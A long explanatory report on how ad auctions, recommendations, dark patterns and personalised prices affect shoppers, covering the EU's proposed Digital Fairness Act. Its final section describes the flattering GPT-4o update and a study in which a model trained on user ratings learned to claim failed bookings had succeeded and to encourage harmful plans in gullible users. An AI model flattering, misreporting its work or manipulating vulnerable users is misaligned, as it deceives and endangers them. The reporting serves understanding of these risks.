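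Such a belief can be comforting, for instance to someone who finds that many others share their unusual interest. It can also mislead, because a feed reflects what held a person's attention, including things that upset them. On X, as described earlier, the posts that the ranking promoted tended to run against users' own values. A girl who worries about her weight might take a feed full of dieting videos as a sign that she needs to diet, when the software may only have recorded how long she watched the last few.

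Interviews show that people draw conclusions about themselves from their feeds, but they don't show how much those conclusions change people. Researchers could test this the way Summers and colleagues tested adverts. They would show two groups the same dieting videos and tell only one group that an algorithm had chosen the videos based on what they had watched before. If that group felt worse about their bodies than the other group, being told this would be the cause, since both groups would have had the same bodies to compare themselves with.

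## How recommendations and targeted advertising affect purchases

An advert may affect how a woman sees herself, but the advertiser usually wants her to buy something. If she does, the seller and the platform both earn money, but she may end up better or worse off. For example, the advert may have led her to a better lamp than she would have found alone, or to the same lamp at a higher price.

### The advertising auction

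Whenever a space for an advert comes up in a feed, the platform holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. In Meta's auction, the highest bidder doesn't always win. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction* gives the approximate formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action, such as a purchase. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to take that action. For purchases, according to Jon Loomer's Pubcast (2025), Meta looks at signals such as the user's past purchases, items added to online baskets and time spent on product pages. Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook* explains that ad quality is an adjustment that depends partly on whether people hide the advert.

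Suppose a bicycle maker bids $40 per purchase and Meta predicts a 0.5% chance that the user will buy, so showing her the advert is worth $0.20. A lamp seller bids $10, but Meta predicts a 3% chance, so that advert is worth $0.30 and wins. If many people had hidden the lamp advert and Meta deducted $0.12 for quality, its value would fall to $0.18 and the bicycle advert would win.

The formula resembles the one that ranks posts, except that advertisers set the weights through their bids. It doesn't directly include the price the user pays or what the product is worth to her. Suppose two shops each buy the same lamp for $12. One sells it for $20 and keeps $8, while the other sells it for $25 and keeps $13. If 3% of users would buy at $20 and 2.4% at $25, the first shop can afford to pay up to 24 cents to show its advert and the second about 31 cents. The second shop can outbid the first as long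 as more than about 1.85% of users would buy at the higher price.

An advert may also make little difference to someone with a high predicted chance of buying. If a woman already has a lamp in her basket, an advert might raise her chance of buying it from 30% to 31%. Another advert might raise a stranger's chance from zero to 2%, which adds twice as many sales, but with equal bids the auction favours showing the advert to the woman. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) describes a field experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang in which adverts worked best on people who were already likely to buy. The advertising platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from the adverts and charged the merchant about 8.12%.

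### Four reasons why people buy more

Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, the value she places on a purchase minus the price. A recommendation or advert can increase sales in at least four ways, which affect her surplus differently. The examples below use invented figures and lamps that cost $20 each.

| Effect | What she would have done | What she does | Change in her surplus |
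|---|---|---|---|
| Better match | Buy a lamp worth $24 to her | Buy a lamp worth $30 to her | +$6 |
| Earlier purchase | Buy the lamp next month | Buy it today | Close to zero |
| Higher willingness to pay | Leave a lamp worth $18 to her | Buy it because a high rating makes it seem worth $22 | −$2 |
| Steering | Buy a lamp worth $30 to her | Buy a lamp worth $27 that earns the shop more | −$3 |

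The shop records a $20 sale in every case, so its sales data alone can't tell it which of these happened.

### Better matches

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured the value of matching by removing the personal data it depends on. On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, the Chinese marketplace Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose home-page recommendations for a random group of customers. The experiment covered 555,800 people, including the control group.

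Without data on people's past clicks and purchases, the software recommended popular products instead. CKGSB (2024), Sun's business school, reports that the range of recommended products shrank from 4 million to about 280,000. The value of purchases from the recommendations fell by 81%, and small and medium-sized sellers lost 90%.

The 81% figure greatly overstates how much less people bought, because many of them used the search bar instead. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, found that extra purchases through search offset 52.8% of the loss. Search also already accounted for far more sales than the home page, so their figures imply that purchases through the two together fell by only about 5%. Some customers may also have bought what they wanted the next day or on another site, which a one-day experiment can't detect.

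Recommendations also gave people new ideas about what to buy. Customers in the group without personal data saw more than four times as many furniture and grocery products, which appeal to almost everyone, and then searched for about 20% more products in those categories. They tended to use general search terms, perhaps because they had only just thought of buying something. They also saw about 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing and searched for 9% more products in those categories, using longer and more specific terms, as if they already knew what they wanted. Yuan and colleagues call the first pattern demand formation and the second demand fulfilment. They didn't measure whether the people who got new ideas were later happy with what they bought.

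More recent experiments with AI in online shops also don't show whether extra sales come from better matches, more persuasive sales talk or both. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) reports effects on sales ranging from nothing detectable to a 16.3% increase, with the largest gains in search and customer service. Columbia Business School says that the researchers tested seven uses of AI between September 2023 and June 2024 and held prices fixed, so the extra sales didn't come from discounts.

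### Purchases brought forward

If an advert only makes people buy sooner, sales should rise and then dip. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 lamps a week. An advert lifts sales to 130 for one week, and the shop then sells 90 a week for the next three. Over the four weeks it sells 400 lamps, the same as it would have without the advert, but a one-week test would show a 30% gain.

In *Online Ads and Offline Sales* (2014), Lewis and Reiley reported an experiment with 1.6 million customers of a large American retailer. Yahoo showed the retailer's adverts to a random group of them, and their purchases rose by about 5%. The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended, which suggests that people weren't just buying sooner. However, the campaign targeted existing customers and did not choose products for each person. A modern advert that shows someone the lamp she left in her online basket could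 be more likely to bring forward a purchase she would have made anyway.

### Raising what people will pay

Even a recommendation that contains no information can make a product seem more valuable. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, which reports three experiments with digital songs. In one, they showed students randomly assigned ratings of one to five stars and presented these as predictions of how much each student would like a song.

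Each extra star raised what the students would pay for a song by 12% to 17% on average, according to an article by the researchers that The Lowdown Blog (2018) reposted. An earlier account, Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), gives a range of 10% to 15%.

Paying more for a higher-rated product can be sensible, because an honest prediction is useful to a buyer who doesn't know the product. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which everyone had to listen to a sample of the song before naming a price, and the ratings still affected the prices. In a further experiment, they deliberately added errors to a real recommender system's predictions and found similar results.

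Random assignment makes this strong evidence that ratings can change what people will pay. But the three experiments included only 169 students, and a song costs very little. People may rely less on a predicted rating when they buy something expensive, such as a sofa, because they have more reason to compare alternatives. The result also matters more if a shop inflates its ratings, because that would push people towards paying too much, whereas random errors would lead them to overpay for some products and underpay for others.

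### Steering people towards profitable products

A shop has a reason to list its more profitable products first. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied an experiment in which a large online retailer replaced a list of bestsellers with personalised rankings for some customers. These customers searched more and bought more. Using a model, the researchers found that the rankings gave some weight to profit. Even so, shoppers received a substantially higher consumer surplus from them than from the bestseller list. The researchers suggest that a retailer may have reason to serve its customers well because it wants them to return. Uğurel and Yabe note that the gains were uneven.

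*Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on more than 600,000 households. For six months, a telecommunications company randomly varied the prices and on-screen positions of the films it offered them. People in that country read from left to right, so they noticed films on the left of the screen first. A price rise put them off these films less than it put them off films elsewhere on the screen.

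Zhang and colleagues then simulated different rankings. The most profitable ranking gave viewers 8.44% less consumer surplus on average than the ranking that was best for them, and as much as 28.7% less for some sets of films. But the most profitable ranking was no worse for viewers than several recommender systems in common use. Viewers also became more sensitive to the prices of prominent films as the experiment went on, perhaps because they learned that a film's position didn't indicate its quality.

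The two studies are compatible, since a ranking that favours profit can be better for buyers than a bestseller list and still worse than a ranking designed to serve them. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger finds a similar conflict. Cheaper and more valuable products gain the most demand from a higher position, so promoting them helps buyers and increases the number of sales but may reduce revenue.

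If someone buys a film on impulse and regrets it, these estimates of surplus still count the purchase as a gain. Ranking by engagement has the same weakness.

### Price and quality in targeted adverts

The advertising industry says that targeted adverts save people time and money. Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, compared the products in such adverts with what the same people could have found by searching. They asked 487 participants to browse websites on their own computers and send in links from the adverts they saw. The researchers then looked for competing products in ordinary search results. Some days later, they asked each participant to judge the advertised products, the competing ones and some random ones.

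The advertised products more often came from low-quality sellers, and they cost more, by an average of 8.5% according to Jiang's *Discussion “Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare”*. When Schnadower Mustri and colleagues (2024) repeated the study a year later with 490 people, advertised products cost 25% more than those in search results, and sellers with an F, the lowest quality rating, were again more common among the adverts. Identical products also tended to cost more in the adverts.

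Participants found the advertised products more relevant than random ones, but not very relevant. In the second study, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for what people had already searched for. An advert for a lamp someone looked at last week saves them little searching.

One explanation for the higher prices is that a seller with a bigger profit on each sale can bid more, as in the earlier example of two lamp shops. After the first study, the researchers suggested another, based on a 1980 model by the economist Hal Varian. In that model, sellers sometimes charge high prices to customers who don't compare prices and sometimes cut prices to attract those who do.

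The studies compared offers, not purchases, and some buyers might be willing to pay an extra $1.70 to avoid a search. The adverts also introduced people to smaller and less familiar sellers, which tend to appear low in search results. The researchers tested display adverts on websites in Google's Chrome browser and warn that the results may not apply to social media or phones.

Moradi and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti in which people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer purchases, while people who removed theirs became less satisfied with what they had recently bought. Ad blockers remove many kinds of advert, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of targeting.

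Apple's limits on tracking are a closer test of targeting. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Moradi and colleagues report that one study found the change substantially reduced complaints of fraud, and another found that the companies most dependent on Meta's adverts lost 39.4% of their revenue. They point out that the second result shows a loss to shoppers only if those companies were selling good products at fair prices, which the study didn't establish.

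### Adverts matched to personality

Some advertisers try to match the message to the buyer's personality as well as the product to her interests. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers showed adverts to people who had liked pages whose fans tended to be extraverted or introverted.

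In the largest of the three experiments in "Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion" (2017), a beauty retailer's adverts reached about 3.1 million women. Some adverts had a lively, sociable tone for extraverts and others a quiet one for introverts. Women who saw an advert that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one.

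Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected to the study in a 2018 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published it. They pointed out that Facebook looks for the people in the chosen audience who are most likely to respond to each advert, rather than showing it to a random part of that audience. If Facebook showed the quiet advert to introverts who often buy cosmetics and the lively one to introverts who rarely do, the quiet advert would sell more to introverts even if its tone made no difference.

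Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their results partly support this, because each advert sold more to its intended audience. If Facebook had simply found better customers for one advert, that advert should have sold more to both audiences. But Facebook's software could have selected people differently within each audience, so optimisation remains a possible explanation. To rule it out, researchers would have to randomly assign individual people to an advert and count everyone in each group, including those who never saw it.

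The effect was also small in absolute terms. The campaign produced 390 purchases. If half the women saw a matching advert, matching led to about 80 extra purchases, or roughly one for every 19,000 women who saw a matching advert. The researchers compared matching adverts with mismatched ones, so this experiment doesn't show that personality adds anything to the predictions Facebook already makes from people's behaviour.

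### Shopping inside video feeds

Video apps increasingly combine a feed, adverts and a shop. TikTok Shop, which opened in the United States in September 2023, lets viewers buy a product from the video that shows it. Unlike people who use a search bar, who usually know roughly what they want, a viewer may have opened the app only to be entertained. If she can also pay without leaving the app, she has less time to reconsider.

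Critics worry that recommendations and targeted advertising encourage impulse buying, meaning unplanned purchases made with little thought. Much of the research on impulse buying in video feeds and live streams relies on surveys, which can't show whether the videos lead people to buy on impulse or impulsive shoppers seek out the videos.

The best causal evidence comes from settings other than video feeds. In the Alibaba experiment, people who saw more household products later searched for more of them, so a feed can probably prompt purchases that viewers hadn't planned. The ad-blocker experiment suggests that adverts lead to some purchases that people regret. Neither experiment shows how much a video feed adds to either effect.

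TikTok could measure how shopping videos affect purchases by hiding them from a random group of users for several months. Researchers would need to compare the groups' total spending, including in other shops, because someone who buys a lamp on TikTok might otherwise have bought one elsewhere. They would also need to ask people whether they regretted their purchases and count how many products they returned.

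### Scam adverts

The auction can favour fraudsters. Someone who takes $20 for a lamp and never sends it has almost no costs, so he can afford to bid nearly $20 per sale. With a 3% chance of a purchase, showing his advert is worth up to 60 cents to him each time, twice as much as for the honest seller in the first example. The platform has to stop him by removing the advert or lowering its quality score.

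According to internal documents reported by Reuters (2025), Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in one document that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, about four for every person who uses its apps. In another, it put the revenue from these adverts alone at about $7 billion a year.

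Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", according to Indicator. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach, and Mobile Marketing Reads reports that Meta pointed to its removal of more than 134 million scam adverts. The removals show that Meta was taking action, but the figure does not measure the share of scam adverts it caught. After the Reuters report, two US senators asked the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to LexisNexis.

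Reuters also found that Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta made advertisers it suspected with less certainty pay more to win auctions, a penalty that works like a lower quality score in the auction formula. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that Meta expected to sell fewer scam adverts this way but to earn more from each one it sold. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

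Those tests suggest that the penalty protects some users, and that Meta didn't profit from it overall. But the threshold for a ban leaves many likely fraudsters in the auction. If Meta's software correctly rated 100 advertisers as 80% likely to be frauds, about 80 would be frauds, and all 100 could keep advertising if they paid a higher price.

Users who engage with scam adverts may see more of them, according to Mobile Marketing Reads, so personalisation can concentrate the harm on those users. The advertising system may therefore rate someone who has fallen for one false investment offer as more likely to respond to the next.

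## Dark patterns and personalised prices at the point of sale

An advert can bring people to a product page, but most people who reach one leave without paying. A shop can raise the share who pay by redesigning the last few screens before payment, or by charging different customers different prices.

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make. The table shows how four dark patterns might work on someone buying the $20 bicycle lamp.

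| Pattern | Example | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| False scarcity | "Only 2 left", when the warehouse is full | People value scarce things more and fear missing out |
| Hidden fees | A $4 handling charge appears on the last page | She has already filled in her address and doesn't want to waste the effort |
| Preselected options | The shop has already ticked a box for $3 insurance | People tend to keep whatever is set for them |
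| Obstructed cancellation | She joins a delivery club with one click but has to phone to leave | People put off tedious tasks |

The first three explanations follow *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), which matched each design to a known bias in human judgement. It lists no bias for obstructed cancellation, because that design can stop even someone who understands what the company is doing. But companies earn the most from it through people who sign up expecting to cancel in time and then don't.

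### Counting dark patterns in shops

Mathur and colleagues wrote software that imitates a shopper. It opened about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, tried to put each product in the basket and go to the checkout, and saved the text it found. The researchers grouped similar text and searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of the sites (11%), and popular sites were more likely to have them.

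Low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) and other limited-time messages (88) made up 61% of the cases. The software found only seven sites that slipped extra products into the basket and five with hidden costs. The *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) project page gives the example of a flower shop that added a $3.99 greeting card the customer had not asked for.

The software found few hidden costs partly because it could not always reach the checkout. In a check of 100 product pages, it got there from only 66. It also read only text, so it missed most tricks that rely on colour or layout. The researchers therefore treat 11% as a minimum. A 2022 study for the European Commission found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU, according to *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement by the European consumer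 organisation BEUC.

Neither figure measures how many companies deceive their customers, because a low-stock message can be true and a buyer may find it useful. Mathur and colleagues also looked for outright deception, partly by revisiting sites every four hours for five days to track changes in their timers and messages. They found it on 183 sites, or 1.6%. Some of these had "limited-time" timers that restarted whenever the shopper reloaded the page, according to the University of Chicago.

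### How a test can find a trick

A shop can arrive at a dark pattern through the same randomised tests that companies use to tune feeds. Shops usually target the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy. Suppose a lamp shop shows each of two checkout pages to 100,000 buyers. On the first page, the insurance box is empty and 500 people tick it. On the second, the box starts ticked and 4,000 people leave it that way. At $3 per policy, the second page brings in $12,000 from insurance instead of $1,500.

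Most of the extra 3,500 buyers never noticed the box, but the test does not record this. The designer may have thought the tick was a convenience, and the manager who picks the winning page may see only the revenue. Software that generates page designs and keeps those that sell the most could choose the same page with no person involved. Complaints and refunds could reveal the problem, but few people complain about $3, and many of those complaints would arrive after the test had ended.

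In 2015, the American ticket resale site StubHub tested showing its fees only at the checkout. Until then, it had shown buyers the full price from the start. The experiment covered several million users, some of whom saw the fees late. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021) found in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that these users spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase. StubHub then switched to showing fees only at the checkout across the site.

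Every buyer in the experiment saw the total before paying, so hidden fees can influence purchases without a false statement. People who saw fees late also chose better seats, because a $100 seat looks affordable until the fee raises its price to $120. The effect persisted beyond people's first purchase, so experience gave little protection. The buyers may still have enjoyed the better seats, but many would evidently have chosen cheaper ones, or none, if they had seen the full price while comparing. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the full price up front.

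Some dark patterns have to be created deliberately, such as a countdown timer that restarts when the page reloads, although the shop's owner may not know that it restarts. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supply shops with ready-made dark patterns. Two of these companies openly advertised deceptive messages.

### Mild and aggressive pressure

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) compared different degrees of pressure in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. In their first experiment, about 2,000 American adults answered a survey and then learned that they would be enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan unless they declined. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, with an accept button labelled "recommended" and no plain button for refusing on the first screen. A third group saw an aggressive version, in which people who tried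 to refuse also had to sit through several screens of information.

| Version | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Among 1,000 customers, a plain choice would produce 113 sales and a mild dark pattern would produce 258. An aggressive dark pattern sold even more but made people angry, which the mild one did not. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has most reason to use the mild one, which customers are less likely to notice or report. People with less education were more susceptible to it.

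The price of the plan made no detectable difference to how people responded to dark patterns. This weakens the usual defence that buyers will protect themselves when enough money is at stake. However, nobody had to enter a card number, and people may take less care in a survey than in a shop.

A second experiment tested the designs separately. Hiding information, asking confusingly worded questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Messages urging people to act at once didn't increase acceptance, although Mathur and colleagues found urgency and scarcity messages most often. Perhaps these messages do little, and shops copy them from one another. But the experiment offered an insurance-like service, which can't plausibly sell out, so a warning that only two concert tickets are left could still work.

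### Subscriptions people forget

A subscription keeps charging people who have lost interest until they remember to cancel. Suppose a woman uses a $10-a-month service for six months and then loses interest. If there is a 25% chance before each later payment that she remembers to cancel, she makes three more payments on average. The company earns an average of $90 from her instead of $60, or 50% more.

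Einav, Klopack and Mahoney measured this kind of inattention in *Selling Subscriptions*, using records from a large payment card network. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, a subscription payment can fail, and the customer has to enter new details to keep the subscription. Cancellations rose sharply when cards were replaced, whereas a new card would have made little difference if subscribers had been deciding every month to stay.

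The researchers used this rise to estimate how much ten popular services would earn if every subscriber made an active choice each month. They estimated that inattention increased the companies' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. These estimates come from a model, and some people may have dropped a service they still wanted because re-entering their details was a nuisance. An effect this large still gives companies a strong reason to keep renewals automatic and avoid drawing attention to them.

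The largest American case about subscription design concerned Amazon Prime, which offers fast delivery and video for a regular fee. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of signing up millions of people without their proper consent and making it hard for them to leave. Joining took a click or two, while leaving took six clicks through four pages with fifteen options. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long war poem. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders delayed or rejected clearer designs because these reduced revenue. If so, Amazon kept a design it knew confused people, which is harder to excuse than failing to look into a test.

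Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, for $2.5 billion. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but the judge had ruled before the trial that it broke the law by taking people's billing details before disclosing Prime's terms.

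Amazon agreed in 2022 to let European customers cancel in two clicks, so the longer American process was not technically necessary. The FTC also wrote a general "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

### When a personal price helps and when it hurts

Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. It does not require tricks in the interface, and it can leave buyers better or worse off.

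In the simplest case, two people want an item that costs the shop nothing to supply. One values it at 10 and the other at 4. With a single price, the shop earns most by charging 10, because a price of 4 would bring in only 8 from two sales. The second person doesn't buy, and the first pays exactly what the item is worth to them, so neither gains. If the shop charges them 9 and 3 instead, both buy and both gain 1, while the shop earns 12.

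If the second person values the item at 6, the best single price is now 6, which earns the shop 12 and leaves the first buyer with a surplus of 4. Personal prices of 9 and 5 earn the shop 14 and leave each buyer with a surplus of 1, so the second buyer gains 1 but the first loses 3.

| Values | Pricing | Shop's revenue | Buyers' total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | Single price of 10 | 10 | 0 |
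| 10 and 4 | Personal prices of 9 and 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 and 6 | Single price of 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 and 6 | Personal prices of 9 and 5 | 14 | 2 |

Personalised prices help most when a single price would be too high for some buyers, and hurt buyers most when the single price was already low enough for everyone. In both examples the shop leaves each buyer a surplus of 1, perhaps because it isn't sure how much the item is worth to them and doesn't want to lose a sale. A shop with perfect data and no competitors could charge each buyer the full amount the item is worth to them, leaving no surplus. A rival selling the same item for 5 would prevent this if buyers checked its price.

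In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra tested personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site that charged small employers $99 a month to advertise jobs. They first offered new customers randomly chosen prices and trained a model to predict how different kinds of employers would respond. They then tested the model's personalised prices on other customers.

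The best single price was $327. Moving to it from $99 raised expected profit by 55%, and personalising prices added another 19%. Compared with the best single price, personalised prices were lower for more than 60% of customers, but customers' total surplus fell because those who paid more lost more than the others gained, as in the second example.

Most of the gain in profit came from finding out that customers would pay a higher price, which required no personal data. The 60% who benefited were better off than they would have been at $327, but many of them would have preferred the original $99. The customers were businesses, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about households.

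### Evidence that shops personalise prices

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a shop is charging personalised prices, because prices also change with time, place and stock. In January 2025, the FTC published early findings from documents it had demanded from companies that advise shops on pricing. Their tools could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements to set prices or choose which products to show. The companies had at least 250 clients, but the findings don't show how many charged individuals different prices.

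The evidence of price differences, though not of personalisation, is clearer for the grocery delivery service Instacart. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published a study in which 437 volunteers in four American cities checked prices for the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest.

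Instacart said it was varying prices at random and did not use personal data. Random variation would weaken the study's most widely quoted estimate, that the price differences could cost a household $1,200 a year, because a household that paid more one week would often pay less the next. But Dubé and Misra used random tests to gather the data they needed for personalised prices, so a company that runs such tests could personalise prices later. Instacart ended the tests within weeks of the study.

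Since November 2025, New York has required shops that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to tell the customer, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A federal judge had earlier rejected a retail association's claim that the law violated free speech. The warning could prompt buyers to look elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether their price is higher or lower than what other people pay. EU law has required a similar notice since 2022.

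### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover all these practices. The Act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). EU countries carry out a directive through their own laws, but the Act would apply directly across the EU. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would cover every trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based. Because the Act would cover even ordinary shops, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues call its title a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026).

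| Subject | Main proposed rules |
|---|---|
| Deceptive design | A general ban on interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate, plus a blacklist of ten practices that the Commission could extend |
| Subscriptions | No paid plan after a free trial unless the customer actively accepts it, reminders before renewal, and online cancellation in a few clicks |
| Addictive features | A way to switch off features that encourage compulsive use |
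| Profiling-based adverts | A ban when the trader is reasonably certain that the person is a minor, or uses sensitive data such as health records |
| Profiling-based prices | A ban on prices likely to harm someone who the trader is reasonably certain is a minor or vulnerable |

The blacklist includes false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Regulators would no longer have to prove in each case that these practices were unfair. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Each country would have to set the maximum fine its own authorities can impose to at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

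Under the narrow price rule, a seller could still legally charge an ordinary adult 9 and her neighbour 3, even if it knew from a profile of her behaviour that she would pay more. The advert rule is narrower than the Commission's preferred option, which, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, included a wider ban on adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

BEUC supports the Act as a way to give people back control of their time and money. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, a network of rights groups, is among those more critical of it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she welcomes the blacklist but objects that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling would stay on until the user switched them off. The Commission had considered turning them off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business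 models and users' experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law.

The evidence on defaults supports her objection, because people tend to keep the settings they are given. But most people who received the limit-setting tool in Allcott and colleagues' trial used it, so an off switch might do some good if companies had to show it prominently. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% wanted addictive features to be opt-in. That figure counts only respondents who already supported EU action, so it is weak evidence of what most users want.

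Industry groups argue that the EU should enforce its existing laws. In a joint statement in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations say the proposal would burden honest European shops while sellers outside the EU ignore current rules. Their argument has merit for pre-ticked extras, which EU law has restricted for more than a decade. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but favours a blacklist. She argues that such designs spread because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, which a blacklist would spare them.

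Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, sets out the objections of CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies. The group says the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could catch useful security reminders. It also warns that companies might have to monitor people to find out who is vulnerable, since the proposed definition covers circumstances such as addiction and financial distress. The articles on adverts and prices partly address this by stating that traders need not process extra personal data to identify such people. But the wider definition also applies to other practices, so companies could still be unsure what they ought to have noticed.

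The Commission expects the proposals to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). That is about €30 per person in the EU and includes the value of lost time as well as money. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the text and may change it. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it can't affect checkout pages before the end of 2027.

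## Chatbots tuned to users' approval and attention

A chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, so it can adapt both the subject and the wording to one person, whereas feeds and shops choose among posts, products and pages that already exist. Many chatbots also keep notes on earlier conversations. If a woman mentions in March that she is lonely, the chatbot may ask in June whether she has made any friends.

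Companies can train a chatbot on much the same signals as a feed, such as ratings of its replies, the length of conversations, or whether people return. If X's feed gives more weight to replies, people see different posts, but the wording of those posts doesn't change. A chatbot trained with more weight on approval writes differently, even to people who never rate anything.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

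In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is praise or agreement that the facts don't justify. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

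The fault arose in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

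A small change in the weight given to users' approval can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into a friend's café. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the chance of a thumbs-up is multiplied by a weight of 0.4 and added to the main score, the frank reply scores higher, by 1.00 to 0.96. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.14 to 1.10.

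OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good, and the users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' response. A test of whether people like a model can't show whether it is sycophantic. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems of this kind, even when the A/B results are good.

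OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company did not separately estimate how much the ratings contributed.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of ratings by training models almost entirely on them. They started with a small model that had already been through safety training and used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

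Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned an error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted to hear that their plans were fine.

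Most real people would not reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy users open to manipulation. The model learned to identify them and treat everyone else properly. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice, and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, but one that can tell the users apart gets all 100. In the main experiment, the users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the result held without that hint.

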